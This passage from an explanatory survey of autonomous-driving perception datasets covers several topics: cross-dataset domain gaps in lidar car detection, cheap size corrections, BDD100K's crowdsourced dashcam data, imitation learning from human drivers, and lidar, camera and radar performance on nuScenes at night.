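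Wang and colleagues then corrected the size of each detected car's box without changing its position or heading. The KITTI model's score on Waymo rose from 11.9 to 77.1, so incorrect box size accounts for most of its loss there. For a planner deciding whether to brake, detecting a car with a box half a metre too short is much better than missing the car. On nuScenes, the same correction raised the score only from 13.3 to 33.5, but even a model trained on nuScenes scored just 38.1 there.

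Some of the difference in size probably comes from the labels. Waymo's annotators put all vehicles in one class, so trucks and buses raise the average, whereas KITTI has separate classes for vans and trucks. Sales figures also suggest that differences between American and German cars don't explain the whole gap. Cars sold in the United States were 14 cm wider on average than those sold in Germany, but the annotated cars in the four other datasets were 37 cm wider than KITTI's.

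The size explanation also fits PointRCNN better than PIXOR. PointRCNN reduces every scene to a fixed number of points, which partly hides differences between lidars. Adding this step to PIXOR raised the KITTI score of a model trained on Waymo's dense point clouds from 9.8 to 28.6, but lowered the Waymo score of a model trained on KITTI from 28.3 to 13.4. Point density clearly affects some detectors, but evening it out does not reliably improve their scores on another dataset.

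### Two cheap corrections

If size is the main problem, a developer may be able to fix it without collecting a new dataset. The first method that Wang and colleagues tried, statistical normalization, needs only the average size of cars in the new place. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the average length, width and height of cars in the training data from the averages in the new place.
2. Add these differences to every annotated car box in the training data.
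3. Stretch or shrink the laser points inside each box to fit, and put them back in the scene.
4. Train the existing detector a little further on the altered scenes.

The second method is to train the detector further on ten labelled scenes from the new place. These are single frames, not the 20-second recordings that nuScenes calls scenes. For PointRCNN trained on KITTI, the 3D scores on easy cases were:

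| Tested on | Uncorrected | Statistical normalization | Ten labelled frames | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse | 27.7 | 48.2 | 49.2 | 57.8 |
| nuScenes | 13.3 | 23.9 | 21.7 | 38.1 |
| Lyft | 51.8 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 87.3 |
| Waymo | 11.9 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 85.3 |

Normalization closed more than half of the gap on Waymo, and using ten frames closed 80% of it. Even with the better method for each dataset, a gap of 9 to 14 points remained. The remaining gap was larger for some models trained on other datasets and tested on KITTI. With ten KITTI frames, the Argoverse model reached 49.7 on KITTI, 33 points below the model trained there. For cars 50 to 70 m away, normalization raised the KITTI model's score on Waymo from 12.0 to 25.1, compared with 41.1 for the Waymo model.

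Adding the size difference to the finished boxes worked much less well. For the Waymo model on KITTI, it lowered the score from 13.1 to 3.9. The detector had already shrunk its boxes somewhat for KITTI's smaller cars, so the full correction made them too small.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues took the average car sizes from the target datasets' own labels, which a developer entering a new country would not have. When they used national sales figures instead, the KITTI model reached 69.9 on Lyft, close to the 73.3 in the table, but only 22.8 on Waymo, compared with 53.3 using the dataset's own averages. The large drop on Waymo would be expected if its boxes reflect its labelling rules as well as the size of local cars.

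On KITTI, the models from Lyft and Waymo needed only 20 labelled frames to match a model trained from scratch on 500. A few local labels can teach a detector the size of local cars, but they do little to help it handle rare events, which such a small sample is very unlikely to include.

### Better abroad than at home

The model trained on nuScenes often scored higher on other datasets than on nuScenes itself. The effect is clearest in bird's-eye view on moderate cases, which include partly hidden cars and extend to 70 m. There the model scored 40.7 on nuScenes, 56.6 on Argoverse, 68.2 on Waymo and 71.4 on Lyft. The effect is weaker in 3D, where the model scored 21.2 on nuScenes, 17.1 on Argoverse, 25.0 on Lyft and 30.8 on Waymo. The model did not score higher on KITTI than on nuScenes by either measure.

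Wang and colleagues concluded that sensor quality matters more in testing than in training. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams, while KITTI's has 64. If KITTI's beams are spread evenly over their vertical field of 26.8°, neighbouring beams are about 37 cm apart at 50 m, so about four of them hit a car 1.5 m tall. With half as many beams over the same angle, only about two would. A detector may learn the shape of cars well enough from nearby examples in sparse data, but more training won't help it detect a distant car that returns almost no points.

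This is plausible, but each score comes from a different test set and some test sets are easier, which weakens the comparison. Comparing models on the same test set is fairer. The nuScenes model scored 68.2 on Waymo's moderate cases, again viewed from above, compared with 72.3 for the Argoverse model, 77.6 for Lyft's and 85.9 for Waymo's own. Training on sparse data may well have lowered its score. But no model did well on nuScenes, where the Waymo model scored only 28.9. The datasets also differ in their cities and labelling rules, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the lidar.

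If the conclusion is right, a team with one expensive lidar should use it to record the test set, because testing on data from a sparse lidar would make a good detector look worse than it is.

### Adapting without labels

Much later research tries to adapt a detector to a new place using unlabelled recordings from there. The usual method makes two copies of the original detector, a teacher and a student. The teacher labels the new recordings with its own predictions, called pseudo-labels, and the student trains on them. The teacher's parameters are then updated as a slow-moving average of the student's. To narrow the difference between lidars, researchers often add or remove beams at random during training.

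The student can, however, learn the teacher's mistakes. Zhao, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Multi-Modal Assistance for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation on Point Cloud 3D Object Detection*, try to limit this with camera images, on the grounds that a car looks much the same in a photograph whichever lidar the recording vehicle carries. Their system links the laser points on each object to features of its image and to a written description generated by a language model. It also uses an image detector to find distant objects that the lidar detector tends to miss. At test time it needs only the lidar. It was generally the best method in seven of nine combinations of detector and dataset pair, with the datasets drawn from KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo.

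That improves on other methods, but the starting point was low. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) cites work from 2024 in which adapting from Waymo to nuScenes without labels still gave a mean average precision (mAP, the average of AP over the object classes) in the teens.

### A taxi and a bus in Japan

Public datasets differ in country, labelling rules and sensors all at once. Tanaka and colleagues at TIER IV, a Japanese self-driving company, removed most of these differences by recording about 21,000 frames with a robotaxi and 13,000 with a robobus in the same region of Japan, and labelling both by the same rules. The taxi had a 128-beam lidar on the roof and smaller ones around it. The bus had several lidars at the front, rear and front corners, because a single one on the roof would leave large blind spots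 beside such a tall vehicle.

A detector trained on the taxi data scored 53.1 mAP on the bus data, compared with 62.0 for one trained on the bus data. These scores use the nuScenes distance rule, so they can't be compared with those of Wang and colleagues. The AP for cars hardly fell, but the AP for buses was only 36.4, and it rose to 86.6 when the team trained on both sets. The two vehicles may have encountered somewhat different traffic, so the loss might not be entirely due to the lidars. Still, it suggests that new sensors alone can lower a detector's score by several points, even when the country and the labels stay the same.

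Further training on a labelled tenth of the bus data raised the score from 53.1 to 61.8, almost level with the detector trained on all of it. Training with pseudo-labels lowered the score slightly, to 52.0, and the AP for pedestrians dropped from 65.0 to 58.6. The team suspects that its labelling model struggled with small objects. Pseudo-labels may work better when the original detector is much less accurate, since there is more to gain from finding objects at all.

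### Training on several datasets at once

A developer could also train a detector on many datasets from the start instead of adapting it afterwards. Tanaka and colleagues note that training a 3D detector jointly on public datasets often gives worse results on each one than training on that dataset alone. In their experiment, however, joint training raised the score from 58.6 to 63.3 for the taxi and from 62.0 to 64.5 for the bus. Further training on each vehicle's own data raised the scores to 64.7 for the taxi and 65.6 for the bus.

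*UniFlow* (2025) offers an explanation that would account for the difference. It studies scene flow, the task of estimating how each laser point moves between scans. Joint training improved results on this task for both familiar and unfamiliar datasets, even though the sensors differed. *UniFlow* suggests that detection is harder to combine because people define the classes differently in each dataset, whereas motion is the same whichever lidar records it. The Japanese experiment, with its shared labelling rules, fits this idea, as does Waymo's practice of counting trucks as cars.

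Lidar models that avoid object classes have also worked well when the sensor changes. *Into the LidarVerse* (2026) describes a model that compresses and reconstructs scans from lidars with 32, 64 and 128 beams. Training one model on all three kinds gave better reconstructions than training a separate model for each, and the model could handle a scanning pattern from a dataset it wasn't trained on. This doesn't yet show that one detector can work with every lidar, because reconstructing a scan is a different task from finding the pedestrians in it.

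When a comparison between datasets depends on class labels, researchers have to reconcile the labels by hand. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026), a study of software that assigns a class to each laser point, reduced the labels of KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo to ten shared classes before testing. This makes the comparison fair, but it merges or drops rarer categories, which developers concerned about rare cases would want to keep.

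### Moving the cameras

Camera-based detectors can lose even more accuracy when the sensor layout changes. A camera's height, angle and focal length determine how large a car appears at a given distance, so a detector trained on one set of cameras will misjudge distances with another. *CoIn3D* (2026) tested this by re-rendering the nuScenes validation scenes as Waymo's cameras would have captured them, so that only the cameras changed. Direct transfer gave an mAP of 0.126, against a reference score of 0.436. The paper's method, which corrects for the camera layout, reached 0.401, closing almost nine tenths of the gap.

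*CoIn3D* found that simply mixing nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft did not improve camera-based detection, and it attributes this to the datasets' different camera layouts. Labelling rules are therefore unlikely to be the only reason joint training disappoints, at least for cameras.

Some newer detectors skip adaptation. *WildDet3D* (2026) trains a model to find whatever object a user names or outlines, using a mixture of indoor and outdoor datasets that includes KITTI and nuScenes. Tested on Argoverse 2 without any training there, the model scored 40.3 on a combined detection measure, compared with 23.8 for the best earlier model. That is a large improvement in transfer, but without a score for a model trained on Argoverse 2, it is hard to say how much of the gap is left.

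The gap is larger on real roads than on re-rendered ones. On Waymo sequences with steep slopes, a detector trained on nuScenes using the *CoIn3D* method scored 0.516, and one trained on Waymo scored 0.638.

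## BDD100K, tens of thousands of drivers with one camera each

BDD100K came from tens of thousands of drivers, each with one forward-facing camera and no lidar or radar, whereas all of KITTI came from one car. BDD100K shows that a camera-only dataset can still cover a wide range of scenes.

*BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes 100,000 video clips that drivers uploaded through Nexar, a dashcam company. Each clip lasts 40 seconds, for a total of about 1,100 hours. The clips come from more than 50,000 rides, mostly in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and show city streets, residential areas and highways. Roughly equal numbers were filmed during the day and at night. GPS and motion sensors in the driver's phone recorded where the car went.

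Every clip has tags for weather, type of scene and time of day. The six weather conditions include rain and snow. A neural network trained to predict the weather and scene tags was right only about 50 to 60% of the time, so some of the categories may be hard to tell apart.

### One labelled frame per clip

Annotators drew boxes around ten kinds of object in the frame at the tenth second of each clip. That gives 100,000 labelled frames, two and a half times as many as nuScenes, with much less similarity between frames. With about two clips per ride and the same illustrative correlation of 0.9 as before, they are equivalent to 100,000/1.9, or about 53,000 independent frames, compared with 1,100 for nuScenes. The true figure is probably lower because some drivers contributed several rides, but the difference is still very large.

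Yu and colleagues also labelled 2,000 clips at five frames per second, for software that tracks objects through video. A model trained on 278,000 frames from 1,400 of these clips reached a detection AP of 28.1%. Adding 70,000 frames from 70,000 other clips raised it to 30.7%, although the tracking set already had far more labelled boxes than the added frames. The team didn't test 70,000 more frames from the same 1,400 clips, so some of the gain may come from quantity alone. But variety is the more likely explanation, because neighbouring frames add so little.

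Recording with many different cars may also keep a model from overfitting to one vehicle. Cityscapes, an earlier dataset of German street scenes, was recorded from its creators' own car. When Yu and colleagues tested a Cityscapes-trained model on their American images, it made mistakes in the lower part of the picture, and they suspect that it had overfitted to the bonnet of the Cityscapes car. It also mistook sky for buildings and failed to recognise American traffic signs. Cityscapes covers 50 cities, so even a dataset recorded in many places can have a quirk that comes from the recording vehicle.

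### Training by day and testing by night

To measure how much the conditions in the training data matter, Yu and colleagues trained the same detector on several sets of 30,000 images each. One set contained only daytime images and another only images taken at night, dawn or dusk. Two more sets separated city streets from all other scenes, and the last was a random mixture. Since the sets are the same size, differences in the scores can't be due to the number of images.

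| Trained on 30,000 images | City | Non-city | Daytime | Non-daytime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 29.5 | 26.5 | – | – |
| Non-city | 24.9 | 24.3 | – | – |
| Daytime | – | – | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Non-daytime | – | – | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mixture | 28.7 | 26.6 | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The scores are AP as a percentage, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. They look low because the strictest thresholds require an almost perfect box. At a threshold of 0.5 alone, the daytime detector scored 56.0 on daytime images and 46.1 on the others.

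On the stricter measure, the daytime detector lost 7 points outside daytime. It would be natural to call all of this a domain gap, but the detector trained on non-daytime images also did slightly worse on them (25.3) than on daytime images (25.9). Dark images are simply harder for a camera, whatever the training. On the same non-daytime images, the daytime detector was only 1.7 points behind the non-daytime one and 2.4 behind the mixture. Most of the 7-point drop therefore seems to come from the difficulty of the images, which more night-time training data would not remove. (The nuScenes recordings, with several sensors on each car, allow a comparison of cameras and lidar at night.)

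The same reasoning changes Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the gap between day and night is much bigger than the one between city and non-city. Their conclusion holds when each detector is tested on both its own kind of image and the other, since the daytime detector loses 7 points and the city detector loses 3. But training on the opposite set instead of the matching one lowered the score by almost the same amount on daytime images (4.7 points) and city images (4.6 points).

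The detector trained on a mixture of daytime and non-daytime images scored 26.0 on non-daytime images, compared with 25.3 for the detector trained only on non-daytime images, even though only about half of the mixture was non-daytime. A plausible reason is that a car has the same shape day and night, and a detector can learn that shape more easily from well-lit images. The detector trained on the mixture did better on small, medium and large objects, which fits this explanation. But the difference is only 0.7 points, and without repeated training runs it could be due to chance.

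City training also beat non-city training on non-city images, by a more convincing 2.2 points. Both training sets had 30,000 images, but the city set probably contained many more labeled objects, because a city street has more in it than an empty highway. AP also gives every class the same weight, and a detector trained mostly on highways gets few examples of pedestrians or bicycles. A team choosing what to label might therefore do better with busy scenes than with a sample that matches the roads where the system will drive.

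The random mixture was at most 1.1 points behind the best detector in every column. For a developer who doesn't know what conditions a car will meet, that is a small loss in exchange for variety.

### 34 trains

Some types of object are still rare in BDD100K. Of the 131,000 objects that annotators tracked in the training and validation clips, 97,000 were cars, 685 were motorcycles and 34 were trains.

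These objects come from 1,600 clips, or about 18 hours of video. If the rest of the dataset is similar, the full 1,100 hours should show about 43,000 motorcycles and 2,100 trains, most of them unlabelled. Labelled examples are therefore scarce mostly because so little of the video has been labelled, and a developer could find more to label by searching the existing video.

This can greatly affect a trained model. Yu and colleagues trained a network on 7,000 images to classify every pixel. Its IoU was 90.2% for cars, 35.5% for motorcycles and 0 for trains. When they trained the network jointly on the 70,000 images with boxes, motorcycles rose to 43.4% and riders from 22.1% to 28.1%, but trains stayed at 0.

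A modest number of well-chosen examples may be enough to help. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that a small increase in long-tail data significantly improved driving models in the corresponding scenarios. But unusual behaviour, unlike a train, is hard to specify in a search, and BDD100K's ten object categories don't help.

### Distance from one camera

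BDD100K's boxes are flat rectangles in the image, with no measured distances to other vehicles. Software can still estimate a distance from one camera if it knows how tall the object is. Suppose a car of height H is at distance Z, and its image is h pixels high. The camera's focal length f, also expressed in pixels, describes how strongly the lens magnifies. The car and its image form two similar triangles that meet at the lens, so h/f = H/Z, and therefore

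Z = fH/h.

In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m high and 50 m away appears 30 pixels high. The software can measure the 30 pixels, but it has to assume the car's actual height. If it assumes 1.65 m, which is 10% too high, it calculates a distance of 1,000 × 1.65/30 = 55 m, an error of 5 m. At 100 m, the same mistake gives an error of 10 m.

When the software mismeasures the car's height in the image, the resulting distance error grows faster than the distance itself. A car 50 m away is 30 pixels high, and if the software measures 29, it puts the car at 51.7 m. At 100 m the car is 15 pixels high, and measuring 14 puts it at 107 m.

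The assumed height usually comes from training data, which connects this problem to the differences in car size between KITTI and Waymo. Software that had learned KITTI's average height of 1.53 m would place a vehicle of Waymo's average height, 1.79 m, at about 43 m when it was really at 50 m. (Waymo's average includes trucks and buses, so the error for ordinary cars would be smaller.)

Crowdsourcing adds to the problem because the focal length, f, may also be unknown, and a 10% error in f has the same effect as a 10% error in H. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-end Learning of Driving Models from Large-scale Video Datasets*, describe their dashcam footage, which came from the same source as BDD100K, as uncalibrated.

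The time until a collision is easier to estimate than the distance. At a constant closing speed, it equals h divided by the rate at which h grows, and both f and H cancel out. If the 30-pixel image is growing by 6 pixels per second, the cars will meet in five seconds, whether the vehicle ahead is a small car nearby or a large one farther away. At 30 frames per second, the image grows by only 0.2 pixels per frame, so the software has to follow the car over many frames.

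Such techniques don't help with vehicles outside the picture. A cyclist coming up beside the car or a van closing in from behind doesn't appear in a BDD100K clip. More cameras could capture them without adding other types of sensor.

### Predicting the driver's next move

The missing views also matter for software that learns to drive by imitation. A driver may see a car in the mirror and decide not to change lanes, but the video shows only a clear road ahead and not the reason for the decision.

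Xu and colleagues built BDD100K's predecessor, the Berkeley DeepDrive Video dataset (BDDV), for this kind of learning. It has more than 10,000 hours of dashcam video and phone sensor readings. The cars were of many makes, and turning the steering wheel has a different effect in each, so the team predicted the car's motion instead of the steering angle. The phone could record that motion in any vehicle.

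In the simplest version, the model chose between going straight, stopping, turning left and turning right over the next third of a second. The team trained it on about 21,800 clips and tested it on separate clips. Random guessing was right 42.1% of the time. A model given only the car's previous speeds reached 80.1%, and one that used the video reached 84.5%.

The video added only about four points, because a car that is moving usually keeps moving. The decisions that matter most, such as stopping for a red light, are a small part of this average. Xu and colleagues show examples in which the model predicts a stop at a red light or behind another car, but they never used it to control a vehicle.

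That omission matters because mistakes accumulate in real driving. A model that drifts half a metre towards the kerb gets images that a careful driver would rarely have recorded, and it may respond by drifting farther. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, tackle this at comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They trained a video generator on up to 400,000 one-minute segments of real driving, about 6,700 hours, and used it as a simulator. In outline:

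1. The generator starts from two seconds of real video and shows what the cameras would see as the driving model steers.
2. A planning model gets the same scene plus one second of the real recording from a few seconds later, so it knows where the human driver ended up.
3. It plans a path back to that point, even if the driving model has drifted.
4. The driving model, which does not see the future, learns to copy the plan.

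The resulting system uses only images from a wide and a narrow camera, and it works in a commercial driver-assistance product. The team trained it on ordinary human driving, without lidar, but needed the simulator to provide examples of recovering from mistakes.

### Ordinary drivers and trained drivers

The number of drivers in a dataset can vary independently of the number of cities or cameras. *Mcity Data Collection for Automated Vehicles Study* (Dong, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) describes nearly the opposite of BDD100K. Three people drove one car, equipped with cameras, lidar and radar, over fixed routes in Michigan for more than 3,000 miles. The team also staged 18 kinds of encounter on a closed test site, in which some of the participants broke traffic rules, to record bad driving.

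Ordinary drivers supply some of this variety without a script. They also brake late, speed and roll through stop signs, and a dataset like BDDV doesn't mark which actions were mistakes. Yu and colleagues propose judging imitation by how well a model predicts what the human did, so a model would score lower for stopping at a red light that the driver ran. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* that a log also contains just one path through each scene and no rating of its quality.

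Variety can also hurt when good drivers disagree. One driver might pull out around a parked van while another waits behind it. A model that averages the two would edge halfway into the other lane, which neither driver would do. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) found in simulated tasks that demonstrations covering a wider range of situations often helped, but inconsistent actions in similar situations made learning harder. Xu and colleagues and Goff and colleagues both reduce the averaging problem by having their models predict several possible motions, each with a probability.

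A careful test driver avoids these inconsistencies, but *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) notes that expert demonstrations contain plenty of successful manoeuvres and few failures or recoveries. A model trained on them may therefore not learn how to recover from dangerous situations.

### How much drivers differ, and whether it helps

*Driving Like Yourself* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured differences between drivers directly. Fifty people repeatedly drove the same four one-kilometre routes in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, runs by the same driver scored 0.941 against each other, while runs by different drivers scored 0.681.

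The scale is 1/(1 + D), where D is a statistical distance between two sets of runs. The scores convert to a D of about 0.06 when both sets come from the same driver and 0.47 when they come from different drivers, more than seven times as large. This probably overstates the difference between drivers, because the team built the measure from the ten indicators that varied most between people. Even so, three drivers are unlikely to represent the range of ordinary driving.

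It is harder to establish whether a model drives better after learning from more people. The closest evidence comes from *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025), which used nuPlan, a dataset of 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. A recording car's sensors also capture how the vehicles around it are driven. The study added some of these vehicles' paths to the training data as extra demonstrations, after recalculating each scene from the vehicle's position.

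They tested the planner on hard scenarios, with a score from 0 to 100 that combines collisions, comfort, progress and other measures. With one vehicle added per scenario, favouring vehicles that turned a lot, the scores were:

| Training scenarios | Recording car only | With a surrounding driver added |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58.6 | 60.3 |
| 10,000 | 62.0 | 72.2 |
| 100,000 | 74.8 | 77.4 |

Some of the gain must come from having more data. But the method added only about 0.75 examples per scenario, because a suitable vehicle wasn't always available. The 10,000 scenarios became roughly 17,500 examples and scored nearly as well as 100,000 without the method, which the extra data alone would hardly explain.

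But the added vehicles also brought more turns and lane changes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of different drivers. The results are also erratic. Choosing the vehicles uniformly at random did just as well with 10,000 scenarios (72.5) but lowered the score to 49.6 with 1,000. Sonmez and colleagues also warn that some of the drivers they copied may have been unsafe.

A dataset from a few test drivers can therefore still contain the behaviour of thousands of other people, if its sensors can measure their movements. This may be the more important kind of variety. In simulations for *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023), varying how other vehicles behaved was crucial for training a robust driving model, while varying the road layout mattered much less. However, the model had built-in knowledge of maps, which would have reduced the benefit of new layouts.

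### Newer collections from many drivers

Researchers recorded large numbers of drivers before crowdsourcing. *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2019) mentions SHRP2, which followed more than 3,000 volunteers over three years. More recent collections are made specifically for training driving models, and some offer more than BDD100K's single view.

*LeRobot goes to driving school* (2025), by the company Yaak, introduced L2D, a dataset from 60 driving-school cars in 30 German cities. Yaak released it with the robotics project LeRobot. The cars are all the same electric model, with the same six cameras covering every direction, and they also recorded steering, pedals, gears and turn signals. The drivers are either instructors with at least 10,000 hours of teaching experience or learners with 10 to 50 hours of practice.

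Yaak treats the instructors' driving as free of mistakes and describes the learners' as having "known sub-optimality". In one example, a learner steers jerkily to avoid an oncoming truck. Yaak planned to add written explanations of such errors, which are not marked in BDDV. Because both groups drive the same cars with the same sensors in the same locations, researchers could use L2D to compare models trained on each group's driving.

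The plan was for the dataset to reach a million episodes and more than 5,000 hours by November 2025. Yaak's metadata lists 100,000 episodes and 19 million frames, which is about 530 hours at ten frames per second.

Web video offers more places but less information about the driver. *GenAD* (2024) introduced OpenDV-2K, which has 1,747 hours of driving videos from YouTube and 312 hours from existing datasets. It covers more than 40 countries and 244 cities, with many types of vehicle and camera position. The people who post such videos are unlikely to be typical drivers, and their videos don't record their steering or pedal inputs. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) describes a system that uses the YouTube videos only for pre-training, where it learns to predict video, and learns to drive from other datasets.

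A dataset with many cars and drivers may still contain little human driving. *OpenLKA* (2025) covers 62 vehicle models and 52 drivers, but 83% of its 389 hours come from Florida tests of lane-keeping assistance, in which the car helps to steer. The other 66 hours are human driving from comma.ai users in more than 80 cities.

| Dataset | Hours | Drivers and vehicles | Camera view | Record of the driver's actions |
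|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 1,100 | Tens of thousands of drivers | Front | Car's motion |
| L2D | 530 of 5,000 planned | Instructors and learners in 60 identical cars | All round | Steering, pedals, gears, signals |
| OpenDV-2K, YouTube part | 1,747 | Unknown number, many vehicle types | Front | None |
| OpenLKA | 389 | 52 drivers, 62 vehicle models | Front | Vehicle control data |

Most systems still start by imitating people, according to *TerraTransfer* (2026), but some developers now try to do without human demonstrations. *DriveZero* (2026) trains a camera-based planner on scenes from nuPlan but replaces the human driver's path with paths from a second model, which learned by trial and error in simulation. This method would still need recordings of varied roads and traffic, but who was driving would matter less.

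## nuScenes, a full sensor suite on two cars

The nuScenes team traded the scale of BDD100K, which used tens of thousands of dashcams, for more sensors on each car. It used two identical Renault Zoes, each with six cameras, five radars and a 32-beam lidar. Cost is one reason to accept such a small fleet. *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* puts the price of the type of lidar on the KITTI car at $80,000, and that of each of the car's cameras at a few hundred dollars.

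The suite covers every direction. Five of its six cameras have a 70° field of view and point 55° apart, so they cover 4 × 55 + 70 = 290°. The sixth faces backwards and has a 110° field of view, which closes the remaining gap and overlaps its neighbours by 20° on each side. An overtaking car stays in view, unlike in TME Motorway. Caesar and colleagues knew of no earlier driving dataset with radar. They recalibrated the sensors about twice a week during six months of recording, which would be hard with thousands of volunteers' cars.

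The locations in nuScenes are much less varied than its sensors. The data come from two districts of Boston and three of Singapore, and Boston supplied 55% of the annotated frames. Of the 1,000 scenes, 19.4% are tagged as rain and 11.6% as night. *ContextualFusion* (Sural, Sahu and Rajkumar, 2024) puts rainy nights at only 1.6% of the data, or about 16 scenes.

### Lidar and camera by type of object

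Because all the sensors recorded the same scenes, Caesar and colleagues could compare PointPillars, a fast detector that uses only lidar, with MonoDIS, which uses only cameras and was the best camera detector in their 2019 competition. Averaged over ten object classes, the two had almost the same mAP, 30.5% for PointPillars and 30.4% for MonoDIS. But they did well on different objects, as the AP for seven of the classes shows.

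| Class | Lidar (PointPillars) | Camera (MonoDIS) |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 68.4 | 47.8 |
| Pedestrian | 59.7 | 37.0 |
| Bus | 28.2 | 18.8 |
| Barrier | 38.9 | 51.1 |
| Traffic cone | 30.8 | 48.7 |
| Bicycle | 1.1 | 24.5 |
| Construction vehicle | 4.1 | 7.4 |

A bicycle has little surface to reflect laser pulses, and a cone is easy to miss in a point cloud but stands out in a photograph. Objects are also harder to detect with lidar when they are far away. According to *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, an object more than 60 m away in KITTI has about 10 laser points but about 400 pixels.

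The sensors don't explain the whole difference, though. MonoDIS, the camera detector, was trained with rare classes oversampled, which would have helped it with bicycles. Megvii, a lidar detector that also balanced the classes, reached an mAP of 52.8%, 22 points above PointPillars, which was level with MonoDIS. The lidar score for bicycles also rose from 1% to 30% when Caesar and colleagues used their map to exclude bicycles away from roads and pavements. Many of the excluded bicycles were probably parked and partly hidden.

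The amount of training data matters too. PointPillars did no better than a simple camera detector when trained on about as much data as KITTI has, but it did clearly better with the full nuScenes training set.

AP measures only whether a detector finds an object roughly where it is, so the team added a broader measure, the nuScenes detection score (NDS):

NDS = (5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10

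The sum covers five average errors: position in metres, size, heading in radians, speed in metres per second, and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. For PointPillars the five terms add up to 3.00, which gives (1.525 + 3.00)/10, or 45.3%. For MonoDIS they add up to 2.32, which gives 38.4%. Most of the difference comes from speed. PointPillars, which uses lidar, was off by 0.32 m/s on average, and MonoDIS, which uses a camera, was off by 1.55 m/s. An error above 1 scores zero, so speed added nothing to MonoDIS's total.

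### Combining the sensors

In 2019, combining lidar and cameras brought little benefit. *BEVFusion* (2022) describes a method that worked much better. It converts the camera images and the lidar points into separate grids of features seen from above, then merges the two grids. In one comparison on nuScenes, the detector scored 57.6% mAP with lidar alone, 33.3% with cameras alone and 66.4% with both. Detection improved most for small and distant objects.

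Cameras work better than lidar for some tasks. When the same system marked out the road surface, crossings and stop lines instead of finding objects, it scored 56.6 with cameras and 48.6 with lidar. At night, the camera version fell to 30.8, below a lidar model's 37.0, and adding lidar raised its score by 12.8 points.

Radar helps most with moving objects. *RaCFormer* (2024) combines radar with cameras, which raised mAP from 29.3% to 44.9% for objects moving faster than 5 m/s, but only from 45.5% to 50.1% for stationary ones. In its tests of sensor failure, AP for cars fell from 71.5% with everything working to 52.8% without radar and 27.2% without cameras. A car with several sensors can therefore keep some of its perception after losing one, unlike a car with only a dashcam.

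More sensors don't always raise the detection score. On the construction-zone drives in *WorkIng*, BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, had a daytime NDS of 76.6%, while the lidar-only CenterPoint had 79.4%. The *WorkIng* car had a 128-beam lidar, which probably left the cameras little to add on large rigid objects such as trucks and barriers. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams, so the cameras can contribute more.

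### Night and rain

In the nuScenes team's tests, the lidar detector PointPillars did worse in the dark even though lidar supplies its own light. Its mAP at night was 36% lower than on the whole validation set. The drop was larger for two camera detectors, at 58% for a version of MonoDIS and 55% for OFT. These are relative drops, so a 36% drop would take an mAP of 30 to about 19.

Later detectors are much better overall, but most still lose around 40% of their mAP at night. The table shows mAP on nuScenes validation scenes and the drop relative to daytime. The first two rows come from *BEVFusion*, the next two from *RaCFormer*, and the last from *Bridging Perspectives* (2025).

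| Detector | Sensors | Day | Night | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 62.8 | 35.4 | 44% |
| BEVDet | Cameras | 33.7 | 13.5 | 60% |
| RayFormer | Cameras | 45.7 | 27.3 | 40% |
| RaCFormer | Cameras and radar | 54.1 | 31.6 | 42% |
| DualViewDistill | Cameras | 51.5 | 30.6 | 41% |

DualViewDistill scores about as well at night as the best camera detector of 2019 did overall. It beat the detector it builds on by 2.8 points in daytime scenes but scored 1.3 points lower than that detector at night.

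The lidar result is puzzling, because darkness should hardly affect a laser. *Robustness of Object Detectors in Degrading Weather Conditions* (2021) tested PointPillars on nuScenes with only two classes, cars and pedestrians, and the mAP was slightly higher at night (55.1%) than by day (52.2%). The same held on two other datasets. So the large drop over ten classes probably comes mostly from the other eight.

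Caesar and colleagues note that night scenes contain very few objects, and under their rules a class gets an AP of zero if the detector never exceeds 10% in both precision and recall. If a detector had an AP of 62.8% on every class by day, and four of the ten classes dropped to zero at night while the rest stayed the same, its night mAP would be 37.7%, close to the 35.4% in the table. *WorkIng* instead left buses, motorcycles and pedestrians out of its night test because it had too few of them. It reports an NDS for CenterPoint of 81.6% at night and 79.4% by day, but warns against comparing the two directly.

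Darkness does degrade camera images, and an image detector in the 2021 study did worse at night. But the ten-class scores can't separate the effects of poor light and missing classes. They also rest on very little data. *See through the Dark* (2025) counts 84 night scenes in the training set and only 15 in the validation set. Those 15 contain about 600 annotated frames, equivalent to about 17 independent ones at the illustrative correlation of 0.9, so DualViewDistill's loss of 1.3 points at night could easily be chance.

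Sural and colleagues argue that the BEVFusion detector relies on its cameras as heavily at night as during the day. They gave their own detector two yes-or-no inputs, one for night and one for rain, and it learned from them how much weight to give each sensor. They report that this improved nighttime mAP on nuScenes by 11.7%. To make up for the shortage of rainy nights, they also generated more than 4,000 samples in a simulator, a quarter of them showing rain at night.

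Another approach is to brighten the images. *DarkDriving* (2026) introduced matched pairs of day and night images for training a model to do this. The model improved the results of detectors trained only on daytime data when it was applied to front-camera images from nuScenes night scenes. It did about as well as a method trained on nuScenes itself.

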